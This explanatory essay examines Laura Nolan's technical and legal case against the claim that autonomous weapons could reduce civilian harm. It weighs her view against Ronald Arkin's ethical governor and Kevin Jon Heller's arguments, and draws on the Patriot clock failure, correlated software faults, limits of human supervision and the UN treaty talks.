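# Laura Nolan's case against the claim that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian harm

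## Why do some people think autonomous weapons could protect civilians?

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Some roboticists and lawyers, most prominently Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology, argue that such weapons could obey the laws of war better than soldiers do and so kill fewer civilians. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who left Google in 2018 over a military AI project, opposes the weapons. In *Killer Robots Considered Harmful*, the summary of a conference talk, Nolan (2022) argues that highly automated systems have a poor record in complex, high-stakes settings and will probably do no better in war.

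The definition includes some weapons that navies have used for decades. Arkin's *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, an essay from about 2013, gives the example of the Phalanx gun on US Navy ships, which can search for an incoming missile, track it and shoot it down by itself. Computing's *Autonomous weapons could 'accidentally' start the next world war, warns ex-Google engineer* quoted Nolan in 2019 as saying that she did not want anti-missile systems banned, since she regards them as under full human control. The harder dispute is over weapons that would select people, or vehicles and buildings with people in them, as targets.

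Most of the argument depends on two rules from the laws of war (international humanitarian law). Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, so a soldier may shoot an enemy rifleman but not a civilian farming the next field. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A commander who flattens an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry breaks this rule, even though the sentry is a lawful target. Because the rule forbids only excessive harm, a lawful attack can still kill civilians.

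Nolan's job was to keep large software systems running. In late 2017, she told the Internet Health Report (2022), she was technical lead of a team responsible for part of Google's cloud infrastructure when a colleague told her that a very big project was coming and that her team would have to help. Google wanted data centres with no connection to outside networks so that it could process classified information for Project Maven, a US military project to analyse drone surveillance footage with AI. She said the system would track every person in an area in close to real time, and that its planners talked of a screen on which a user could click on a house and see a timeline of the inhabitants' contacts. Castelino (2018), in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*, reported that about 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in April 2018, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Nolan finally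 decided to leave over a set of AI principles in which Google renounced weapons but, as she read them, left itself free to do surveillance work. After leaving, she spoke to the *New York Times* and then joined the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. Her objections are technical as well as moral, and in *Why tech workers should oppose Killer Robots* she starts from the observation that all software has bugs.

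### Arkin's argument

Arkin says that he favours no lethal weapon of any sort. He assumes that wars will go on, and asks what would best protect the civilians caught in them. The argument in Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, a paper from 2010, comes down to four premises:

1. Soldiers often break the laws of war, even after training.
2. Fear, anger and the instinct to stay alive are among the causes.
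3. A machine has none of these. It can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if the enemy destroys it while it waits.
4. The right test for such a machine is whether it does better than soldiers, not whether it is perfect.

If a machine passes the test, using it saves some civilian lives. Arkin adds that armies might then have a moral duty to use it. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's position that using precision-guided munitions in urban fighting is a moral imperative.

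For the first premise he leans on a survey that a US Army mental health team carried out among troops in Iraq in 2006. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* put the sample at 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines, and noted that no earlier survey in the series had asked about battlefield ethics. These are the main figures that Arkin takes from it:

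| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% (both groups together) | |
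| Reported mistreating noncombatants | about 10% (both groups together) | |

The 17 per cent figure appears as 70 per cent in the published transcript of *Lethal Autonomous Robots*, a talk Arkin gave in Sydney. The paper has the right number.

The figures are grim, but they mostly measure attitudes. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Wood, 2007), the military's own news report, defines the mistreatment that 10 per cent reported as theft, needless damage to property, or hitting and kicking. In the same report, the Army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, said that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them, which is hard to reconcile with the 10 per cent who said they had. The survey supports the claim that soldiers fall short, but neither it nor Pollock gives a rate of unlawful killing, which is the number a machine would have to beat.

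It does give some support to the second premise. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants as those with low levels. Arkin also describes a video from an Apache helicopter whose crew fired on three men planting bombs beside a road. The third man crawled out wounded from under a truck. One person on the recording reported this, another gave the order to hit him anyway, and the gunner killed him. The laws of war prohibit attacking a wounded man who can no longer fight. Arkin has asked many military lawyers whether his robot should take that shot, and all but one said no.

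The third premise is more certain for some of the machine's advantages than for others. A robot has no fear, and a commander can sacrifice one without hesitation. It can therefore let a suspicious car come closer, where a frightened soldier would have to weigh the driver's life against his own. Other advantages on Arkin's list are forecasts. He expects better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls, and faster merging of information from many sources. He also expects designers to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the habit under stress of bending new facts to fit existing beliefs, which he thinks contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He suggests that a robot serving beside soldiers could report their violations, and that its presence might deter some of them.

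On the fourth premise, Arkin accepts that these robots will kill civilians by mistake, and compares them to self-driving cars, which also kill people but might still be safer than human drivers. Arkin gives two versions of the standard these weapons must meet. In the essay from about 2013, a machine must obey the law better than soldiers do. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how* (Arkin, 2020), it must outperform soldiers "with respect to noncombatant casualties". A weapon could meet the first standard but not the second, because lawful attacks also kill civilians and an army might carry out more such attacks.

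### The ethical governor

Arkin's group also built a prototype of the software that would keep such a machine within the law. It is called the ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. The software sits between the part of the robot's control system that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. In a chapter for UNODA (2017), the UN's disarmament office, Arkin explains its central rule, which is that the robot may attack only if the attack breaks no prohibition and a human commander has obligated it to attack.

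In the prototype, the robot's sensors first label each possible target, for example as a combatant or noncombatant, with a measure of certainty. If the certainty is below the mission's threshold, the robot does not fire. Next, the governor compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions, which programmers have translated into formal logic from the laws of war and the mission's rules, and blocks the attack if any of them match. If none match, the governor looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys, and blocks the attack if it finds none. Finally, to check proportionality, the program searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would stop the target with the least harm around it, and blocks the attack if even that harm is too great for a target of that importance.

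The group tested this in simulation. In one scenario, a drone came upon enemy troops at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a weapon release point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

All of this reasoning starts from the labels the sensors provide. The design assumes a robot can tell combatants from civilians in the confusion of battle and estimate its own certainty. If the sensors label a farmer as a fighter with high confidence, the later checks cannot catch the mistake. Arkin, who calls the research "baby-steps", lists this kind of target recognition among the "daunting problems" still open, along with turning the laws of war into something a machine can use.

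### Arkin's conditions

Arkin (2015) would limit autonomous weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. He argues that a machine on such a mission needs only the moral rules relevant to that situation, which he calls "bounded morality". He would use the weapons in high-intensity war between states but not in counterinsurgency, where they would encounter more civilians. Soldiers would fight alongside them, and a human could override them while they were operating.

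He would restrict the machines to wars between states, but the survey he uses to document soldiers' failings comes from Iraq, where American troops were fighting an insurgency among civilians. The machines might still do better than soldiers in a war between states, though the Iraq figures cannot show by how much.

Arkin has asked for a moratorium rather than a ban since about 2013. In his 2020 version, armies would not use the weapons until researchers had shown them to be safe and effective, and governments would ban them if they turned out not to reduce harm to civilians. He wrote in the 2013 essay that machines would surpass soldiers "not soon and not easily", and in the chapter for UNODA he estimated that ethical software was a decade or two from battlefield use. He also worries about mission creep, because soldiers are good at finding uses for equipment that its designers never intended.

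Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who opposes autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have usually acknowledged.

### Heller and the psychology of combat

A more recent version comes from Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen. Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), argues that critics compare the machine with a soldier who does not exist, one who sees clearly, reasons calmly and does what he has decided to do. Where Arkin dwells on atrocities, Heller dwells on ordinary error, and he draws on decades of psychological research:

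- People who are holding a gun are more likely to mistake other people's objects for guns.
- In a study of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets, 59 per cent were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.
- Police officers under high anxiety made almost twice as many wrong decisions about whether to shoot, and fired on about one surrendering suspect in five.
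- Army Rangers and Navy SEALs in a simulation of combat stress showed mental deficits larger than those from alcohol intoxication.

Proponents also argue that machines do not tire or panic, and that they will improve while human judgement stays the same. In his abstract, Heller therefore calls it "only a matter of time" until autonomous weapons comply with the laws of war better than soldiers. In his conclusion, however, he grants that the machines may not be able to do this yet and that nothing guarantees they ever will. He calls the possibility difficult to exclude, then a page later calls it highly likely.

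The most cautious of these wordings fits his evidence best. He gives a great deal of evidence on how badly people perform and much less on machines. His evidence on machines includes a Chinese company's system that sorts photographs of consumer goods with about 95 per cent accuracy and a detector that recognises certain types of gun about as well, but neither result comes from combat. Some of the human errors he cites could also still happen if a machine replaced the human. In 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military expected an attack from a car of a particular make and model and discounted the signs that it had the wrong one. An autonomous weapon set to find that model might well have picked out the same car.

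### What the claim needs

Autonomous weapons would make civilians safer only if they performed better than soldiers in real war, with bad information and an enemy trying to deceive them. Nolan doubts that engineers can build such a weapon, and Arkin and Heller both concede that none exists yet.

Whether a better-performing weapon reduces civilian deaths also depends on how people use it. If a weapon halves the number of civilians killed per attack but its owners attack twice as often, as many civilians die as before. Heller cites experiments in which public support for military action fell as the expected number of foreign civilian deaths rose, and infers that weapons which spare both soldiers and civilians would make it easier for democracies to go to war. He regards this as the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, though he points out that it applies to every weapon more precise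 than the one before. Some armies also kill civilians on purpose. Arkin lists ethnic cleansing, punishment and strategic advantage among the reasons civilians die in war. He answers that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but commanders choose the targets and write the orders, and a robot without anger would still carry them out unless someone had installed a governor and left it switched on.

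## Why does Nolan say these weapons cannot be made reliable enough?

Nolan's technical argument starts with ordinary software. A system is reliable if it consistently does what its users require, under stated conditions and over a stated time. In her 2019 article, Nolan argues that no amount of testing can find every bug, because what a program does next depends partly on its state, which is everything it holds in memory at that moment. The same program can respond differently to the same input if its memory has changed.

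Each yes/no variable in a program doubles the number of possible states. A program with one such variable has two states, and a program with 30 has about a billion. A computer that checked a million states a second could check them all in 18 minutes, but with 60 variables it would need about 36,500 years. Real programs have far more than 60 yes/no values, and the operating system they run on adds its own state.

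Nolan writes that engineers get around this by starting their tests from a freshly launched, predictable state. They then know how the program behaves just after launch, but not all the ways it can behave later. She also told a House of Lords committee in June 2023 that when a system has state and many interacting parts, the number of possible outcomes grows exponentially, according to the transcript, UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023). Commanders would have to predict the effects of attacks whose time, place and target they had not chosen.

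An accident can happen even if every part works. Nolan told the committee a story she had heard from Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. Two navy pilots held a training exercise while moving aircraft to another base. One of them selected a dummy missile and fired. The aircraft had a simple automatic function that switched to another firing tube if the selected one was blocked, so it launched a live missile instead. The function worked as its designers intended, but it had no information that this was an exercise.

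### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

A weapon that works well when freshly started can later fail because of its state. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by auditors who work for the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time. Nolan does not use this example herself; when she mentions the Patriot, she means its friendly-fire incidents.

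The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict where a missile would be next, the software converted this count into a form with decimals, using registers only 24 bits long. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost a little precision. The resulting error was about one part in a million of the time since the system was switched on. The radar relied on this time to place its "range gate", the area of sky where it would look for the missile next, so the gate drifted as the hours passed:

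| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours the missile would be outside the gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100.

The Army had designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, where it would move often and run for only a few hours at each site. Restarting it took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero, so a short test that began with a restart would have found almost nothing wrong. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours, and five days later it released corrected software. But officials did not work out how long a battery could run before it became useless. On 21 February they warned users of "very long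 run times" without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The case supports Nolan's criticism of tests that start from a fresh state. It is weaker evidence that testing cannot find such faults, because a day-long test would have found this one, and the Army later ran an endurance test. Army officials had assumed that nobody would run a battery for so long.

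### Why war is hard to test for

In the slides for a talk, *Autonomous Weapons and Moral Distance*, Nolan (2020) says comprehensive testing is impossible because war is not a "closed world" and is not stable. Chess is a closed world, since its rules specify every piece and every move. Nobody can list everything a weapon might encounter in a town under attack, and the list would change as the fighters changed their tactics. In *Rise of the killer robots*, a 2020 interview in The Irish Times, she adds that engineers can't get a war to test in whenever they need one.

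An enemy also has reason to make the conditions unfamiliar. The Ploughshares Monitor's *Why AI-controlled weapons are a bad idea* (2021), an account of a webinar with Nolan, gives the example of fighters who learn that someone is tracking them and change their routines. Fighters can also try to deceive the weapon's sensors. Nolan points out in her 2019 article that people can fool both image recognition and lidar, which measures the surroundings with laser pulses. People can fool soldiers too, but a trick that works on one copy of a recognition program will probably work on every other copy.

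A program can do well in tests without learning to recognise its target. Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk who gave evidence alongside Nolan, explained that it may learn the background better than the object. Suppose that most of the tanks in its training pictures stood on sand. The program might come to rely on the sand and miss tanks in a forest, but the army buying it would see only its good scores on pictures like the training ones.

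More varied training pictures would help, but in 2023 Nolan told the Lords that the combat datasets needed to build weapons "do not really exist". The few military datasets she knew of were small and private to the forces that had collected them. Footage from later fighting may have filled some of this gap. But the *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that Nolan had joined by 2019, still described suitable, up-to-date data as hard to obtain in a conflict. Footage is also of limited use unless each image is correctly labelled, and after a strike nobody may know whether the person on the screen was a fighter. ICRAC adds that AI systems need frequent updates to stay useful, but a large update can damage parts that used to work, so engineers have to recheck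 the system each time.

Finally, Nolan worries about hacking. She writes that nobody has ever built a computer system that cannot be hacked, and that attackers have broken into systems that were never connected to the internet. If they took over an autonomous weapon, they might change its behaviour without anyone noticing straight away, because nobody is directly controlling it. However, a weapon that can work without a radio link gives attackers one less way in than a remotely piloted drone does.

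Many of these concerns also appear in recent work on military AI. Rajan and Badman (2025), of Harvard, argue that AI-powered weapons bring new risks, including "poor reliability in unfamiliar environments". Stop Killer Robots, the campaign Nolan joined, warned in comments on a draft UN text that realistic simulations can indicate only how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, meaning those that always give the same output for the same input and state. According to other evidence to the Lords, published by UK Parliament, two runs of the same test may give different results with less predictable systems, and it is unclear whether anyone has a proven way of testing them. These are reasons to expect errors outside the conditions tested, but they don't measure how often a weapon makes them in combat.

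### When every machine has the same fault

Nolan told The Irish Times that these weapons were "almost certain" to kill civilians or friendly soldiers by accident, and said they might also damage nuclear plants. She told Benson, in *A.I. experts say killer robots are the next 'weapons of mass destruction'*, that the software that would control such weapons often behaves in ways its makers do not intend. Arkin also expects fatal mistakes, but he and Nolan might differ on how large an accident could be, because an army may run the same software on a great many weapons.

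Suppose 1,000 soldiers each have to decide whether to shoot, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly killing a civilian, independently of the others. On average, ten civilians would die. The death toll would exceed 20 in fewer than one in 500 such operations, and the chance of 1,000 deaths is practically zero.

Now suppose 1,000 identical machines replace the soldiers. There is a 1 per cent chance that a shared fault makes every machine kill a civilian by mistake, and otherwise they make no mistakes. The average is still ten deaths per operation, since 1 per cent of 1,000 is ten. But in 99 operations out of 100 no civilian dies by mistake, and in the other operation 1,000 do.

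Real soldiers and machines would differ less than this. Soldiers' mistakes are not independent, because a false intelligence report or an unlawful order can mislead a whole unit. Machines with the same fault may not all meet the conditions that trigger it at the same time. The Patriot's clock error, for example, disabled a battery only after about 20 hours of running. Shared software is also easier to repair, since one correction works for every copy, although the Patriot's correction reached Dhahran a day late.

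The example still shows a weakness in judging these weapons by their average record. A fleet could look much safer than soldiers through years of trials only because a rare fault shared by all its weapons had not yet occurred.

Errors can also build up inside a single system. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that military AI is a series of algorithms that build on one another, each with very low reliability. Even four algorithms that each got 95 per cent of cases right would all be right in only 81 per cent of cases, if their errors were independent.

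### From possible states to failure rates

A large number of states does not by itself imply a high failure rate. A program that adds two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, more than 18 billion billion, but it can be right every time because one simple rule covers them all. Nolan shows that tests cannot rule out every fault, but she does not estimate how often the remaining faults would kill someone. Arkin's argument requires only that this rate be lower than the rate for soldiers.

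Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program meets its specification in every state, so they don't have to test each one. Nolan accepts that methods exist for building safety-critical software, but in 2019 she described research on safety-critical autonomous systems as in its infancy and thought the problem might have no solution. In 2025 ICRAC went further and said that the tools to verify AI systems do not yet exist. A proof might well have exposed the Patriot's clock error, because engineers can state exactly what a clock should do. For target recognition they have much less to prove the program against, because they have no exact description of what a combatant looks like.

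An army could instead estimate the failure rate from trials. To be 95 per cent confident that a weapon makes a mistake in fewer than one attack in 1,000, it needs about 3,000 trials in a row without a mistake, because a weapon that failed once in 1,000 attacks would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a run (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). An army could run 3,000 trials, but the figure applies to real attacks only if the trials resemble them. Nolan's point about state therefore matters less than her point about war. Engineers can estimate the reliability of a system with an enormous number of states if they can sample the conditions that matter, and she gives good reasons to think that in war they often cannot.

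How much this matters depends on the weapon's task. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in a journal of military ethics, argues that no weapon has a single level of reliability. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and a marine who knows how to keep the sand out will get better results than a novice. An army should therefore ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task and user.

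The article applies this to anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in view and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. This does not matter where all the transmitters are military, but in a mixed area the missile may hit a civilian one, and the article argues that whoever chose to fire it there is to blame. It also suggests that an army might permissibly send an autonomous weapon to clear an enemy trench, within strict limits of time and place, much as it might shell the trench.

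Arkin's narrow missions are a good answer to Nolan's 2019 claim that nobody could build a safe robot that "works predictably in most or all situations", because they do not require one. Her evidence to the Lords in 2023 is closer to the article's position. She wanted limits on where and for how long a weapon may act on its own, and she asked whether armies would use weapons only in settings where engineers had tested them well. She warned against drawing lessons from missile defences, whose operators are on the spot and can look out of the window. A weapon that roams and chooses targets is much harder to assess in the article's terms, because its users may not know what surroundings it will be in when it fires.

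### The comparison with self-driving cars

In the 2020 interview Nolan compared autonomous weapons with self-driving cars. She said large, well-funded companies had been working on the cars for perhaps ten years or more, and nobody knew whether they would ever be good enough for public roads. A car only has to get from A to B without a collision, while an autonomous weapon has to hunt moving targets beyond the range of human communications and decide how much harm to bystanders is acceptable. Nolan saw little reason to expect engineers to solve this harder problem when they might never solve the easier one.

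Engineers have since solved much of the easier one. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American urban areas, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers, adjusting for the parts of each city where its cars drive most:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
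|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Over the whole distance, that is about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93 per cent. The comparison no longer supports Nolan's forecast and now helps Arkin, who also made it.

But driving is a much easier problem than war. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. Other road users also mostly want to avoid collisions. A weapon guarding a fixed perimeter might have surroundings nearly as familiar as a mapped street, but the people approaching it may be trying to deceive it.

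A self-driving car that cannot identify an object can usually slow down or stop, and Arkin's robot can similarly hold its fire. But enemy fighters who learned that the robot would not fire at people without visible weapons could hide their rifles until the last moment. Commanders would then be tempted to lower the level of certainty required before the robot shoots, which would reduce the protection for civilians.

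Self-driving cars are also easier to compare with human drivers than autonomous weapons are with soldiers. American regulators require companies like Waymo to report their crashes, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities. Even so, Waymo says that no perfect comparison is available. Armies have no similar count of soldiers' mistakes to compare with a weapon's.

Autonomous weapons also lack a record of use as extensive as Waymo's. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, or roughly one every five million miles, so Waymo needed tens of millions of miles before a lower rate could be clearly distinguished from chance. An army could collect a comparable record only by using its weapon in a great many real attacks, before it knew whether the weapon was safer than soldiers.

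## Can a machine make the judgements that the laws of war require?

The laws of war protect civilians, and they also forbid soldiers to attack an enemy who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight on. At the 2021 webinar described by The Ploughshares Monitor, Nolan used surrender to show why such rules are hard to program. An engineer can program a machine to treat raised arms as surrender, but a person who is injured or tied up can't raise them, and no engineer can list every other way of giving up.

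Suppose a camera shows an enemy soldier lying still beside a wall. The law protects him if a wound has knocked him unconscious, but he is a lawful target if he is asleep or waiting in ambush. The picture may look the same in all three cases. Part-time fighters raise a similar problem. The Monitor mentions bakers and farmers who go back to work between battles. Soldiers may generally attack such civilians only while they are taking part in the fighting, so whether the same person is a lawful target can change from one day to the next.

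Heller thinks this part of the law is easier for machines. He writes that identifying combatants and recognising surrender "involve little more than object recognition". Schwarz and Renic (2025) disagree in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, a reply in the same journal as Heller's article. Both belong to ICRAC, the group Nolan joined. They cite research showing that human actions are hard for programs to recognise when the viewpoint changes, the weather is bad or the image is poor. Violence is especially hard to recognise because violent acts differ greatly from one another and can closely resemble harmless ones. They also point out that Heller's figure for gun detection comes from a company's promotional video for a product meant for places like shopping malls and hotels.

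Schwarz and Renic accept that more data and better hardware will probably solve some of these problems, and they call the rest an open question. That uncertainty means Heller has not proved his point, but it doesn't show that a machine would do worse than a frightened soldier looking at the same man by the wall. Arkin's robot could at least wait to see whether the man moved.

In June 2023, Nolan made the broader claim to the House of Lords committee that people adapt to each other and to their surroundings, whereas engineers have to script what even the most advanced AI should do in each context. This is less true of newer general-purpose models, which can interpret scenes that nobody scripted, but even a better model can't extract information that an image doesn't contain.

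### Deciding how much harm is too much

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, asked the witnesses whether algorithms could make battlefield proportionality decisions. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Nolan replied that these require knowing the expected military value of the attack, and "there is no way that a weapon can know that". A weapon's sensors cover only the ground around it, while the value of an attack depends on the wider strategy. Destroying a bridge may have great military value an hour before enemy tanks reach it and almost none once they have crossed, though the bridge looks the same.

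Christian Enemark, a professor of international relations who gave evidence beside her, went further, arguing that only humans can judge proportionality at all and that the idea of a machine doing so is arguably "philosophical nonsense". Nolan's objection is about missing information, which a commander could supply beforehand. The commander might specify that a rocket launcher justifies an attack expected to kill at most two civilians. The weapon would then only have to estimate how many people were nearby. Arkin's ethical governor works similarly, comparing the expected harm with the importance of the target. Human gunners also rely on their commander's judgement, and often don't know why a particular crossroads matters.

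Nolan doubts that commanders could judge in advance whether an autonomous weapon's attack would cause excessive damage. Britain backed a set of draft articles on how existing law applies to these weapons, one of which requires commanders to make that judgement. In her comments on the articles, Nolan called this an "impossible task" if the weapon decides exactly what to attack, when and where.

Whether a machine can make the judgements that the laws of war require depends on how much it has to decide. Suppose a commander sends an autonomous weapon to destroy rocket launchers in a stretch of empty desert during the next half hour. He can check the area first, he knows why the launchers matter, and little is likely to change. If the weapon instead searches a whole province for a week, refugees may arrive, or the army may destroy so many launchers that destroying one more would hardly justify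 any civilian deaths. A limit of two civilian deaths per attack would also permit 100 deaths in 50 attacks, and perhaps nobody would have considered that total.

A preset limit also depends on the people who set it. At the webinar, the Monitor's writer was shocked to learn of a tool for estimating collateral damage under which fewer than 30 civilian deaths counted as proportionate. If the estimate came out higher, planners could "tweak the parameters" until it fell. A single figure for every attack cannot test proportionality, because attacks differ in military value.

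Heller accepts that the user of an autonomous weapon can't know every target in advance, but points out that the same is true of some older weapons, such as the CAPTOR, an American naval mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine. Schwarz and Renic reply that the weapons that critics fear would use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. Surroundings matter too, because a submarine at sea rarely has civilians next to it.

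### Can a person supervise the weapon?

One remedy is to have someone watch the weapon and stop it if it goes wrong. Arkin wants a human to be able to override his machines. But Nolan told the Lords that humans are "extremely poor supervisors of machine activity", particularly when the machine is usually right, because the job is boring. Supervisors may therefore become less attentive as the machine makes fewer mistakes. If a weapon makes one mistake in 1,000 decisions, its supervisor may see hundreds of correct decisions before the first wrong one, and must still be alert enough to notice it.

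Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when they have reason to doubt it, adds to the problem. Nolan said that the week before, ChatGPT had criticised some code she had written, and she had accepted a change from it that introduced a bug. She said that researchers had found some ways to start tackling the bias but that eliminating it was "probably a pipe dream".

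People have even less chance of catching a mistake when they are in a hurry. Nolan's 2020 article *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems* discussed a US Army exercise called Project Convergence. The Army boasted that it could detect a target and fire on it within 20 seconds. A person still made the decision to fire, so these were not autonomous weapons, but Nolan asked whether that person was really deciding or just pressing an "I-believe button". Schwarz and Renic cite a report that operators using Project Maven, the system Nolan had refused to work on, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds.

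Nolan also cited the "well-known Patriot friendly-fire incidents from the Gulf War" to show that complex systems are hard to predict. The best-known cases happened in 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, when Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Tornado case is also an example of people failing to correct a machine, because the battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile and the crew fired.

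These incidents complicate her position, because the Patriot is the kind of system she is willing to accept, a missile defence with its crew on site. A supervisor can also be alert and still fail, as the pilot did in Leveson's story, when his aircraft switched missiles without his knowledge. These failures don't make supervision useless. A crew that holds its fire after a false alarm gets much less attention than one that shoots down a friendly aircraft.

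Poor human supervision weakens Arkin's safeguard, but also any treaty that merely requires a person to watch a screen. Schwarz and Renic credit Heller with this point. Nolan advised keeping people actively engaged in the process wherever possible.

### Lord Houghton's challenge

Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the British armed forces, was impatient with the witnesses, who he said wanted to "add complexity" when the committee wanted to make progress. He proposed that armies proceed with caution, keeping meaningful human control and never fielding a weapon whose behaviour people could not understand or forecast. Within those limits, armies could gradually find out whether a machine could be trusted with distinction and proportionality. He pointed out that warships already let defensive systems fire by themselves when a missile is coming too fast for a human to react.

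Enemark answered that no machine could ever pass such a test. Houghton replied that armies would then never reach the point that worried Enemark, and that they could still proceed cautiously.

Nolan was more accommodating. Autonomy adds risk, she said, so an army should use it only where there is no alternative, the gain is worth it and the risks are manageable. She doubted, for example, that anyone would want a weapon to attack a tank column by itself, since a commander would usually prefer to wait until the tanks were in a ravine. But she warned that a ship's defences are a poor guide to a weapon that roams around choosing its own targets. Houghton said he understood the difference, and that advances in technology might still gradually increase what could safely be delegated. Lord Browne then changed the subject, and Nolan never answered Houghton's point about technology.

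Houghton's proposal depends mostly on his first condition. If an army could forecast what a weapon would do at each step, much of Nolan's objection would disappear. But she doubts that tests in one setting can predict a weapon's behaviour in another. A good record against missiles at sea might justify trying the same system against missiles near a coast, but it would not justify sending a weapon into a city to look for snipers. The steps would have to be small, and an army losing a war might not have the patience for that.

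### What Nolan would restrict

In 2019 newspapers reported that Nolan wanted a ban on autonomous weapons, though even then she made an exception for anti-missile systems. By 2023 she was describing something closer to regulation. She said Stop Killer Robots did not want Britain to scrap all its autonomous weapons, and that nobody was asking the country to give up its defences against missiles, rockets and mortars. She wanted a legally binding treaty. Her main question was whether weapons should be allowed to use humans as target profiles, the patterns of sensor data that a weapon treats as a target. She called using humans in this way "very dangerous and problematic".

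She wanted limits on what other autonomous weapons may attack, where they may operate and for how long, and she wanted the rules to take account of whether civilians are nearby. She would apply the rules to autonomy rather than AI, because the meaning of "AI" keeps changing and a weapon can be autonomous without it. She agreed with the committee's chair that an anti-personnel mine is one such weapon.

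Nolan and Arkin could probably agree on a weapon that attacks only incoming missiles. But in the narrow missions that Arkin proposes, such as clearing rooms, the targets are people. Nolan would not accept weapons for these missions even with limits on when and where they operate.

Her position is very close to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), set out in its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. It would restrict the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use.

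### The treaty talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that already bans blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft the "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

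The GGE on LAWS's draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explained on the last day of talks in September 2026 that a weapon counts as autonomous if officers give it only a category of target, such as tanks, and it determines which ones to attack. A weapon sent against a particular enemy formation does not count, because the officers have determined the group of targets themselves. Nolan's worry about commanders' foresight applies mainly to weapons that are given only a category.

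Before that final session, the draft included much of what Nolan had asked for. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) lists the draft's limits on time, space, type of target and number of engagements. Only a human could change a weapon's targets or mission, and people had to be able to deactivate it. The weapons also had to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The draft did not ban weapons that target people, although Human Rights Watch wanted it to.

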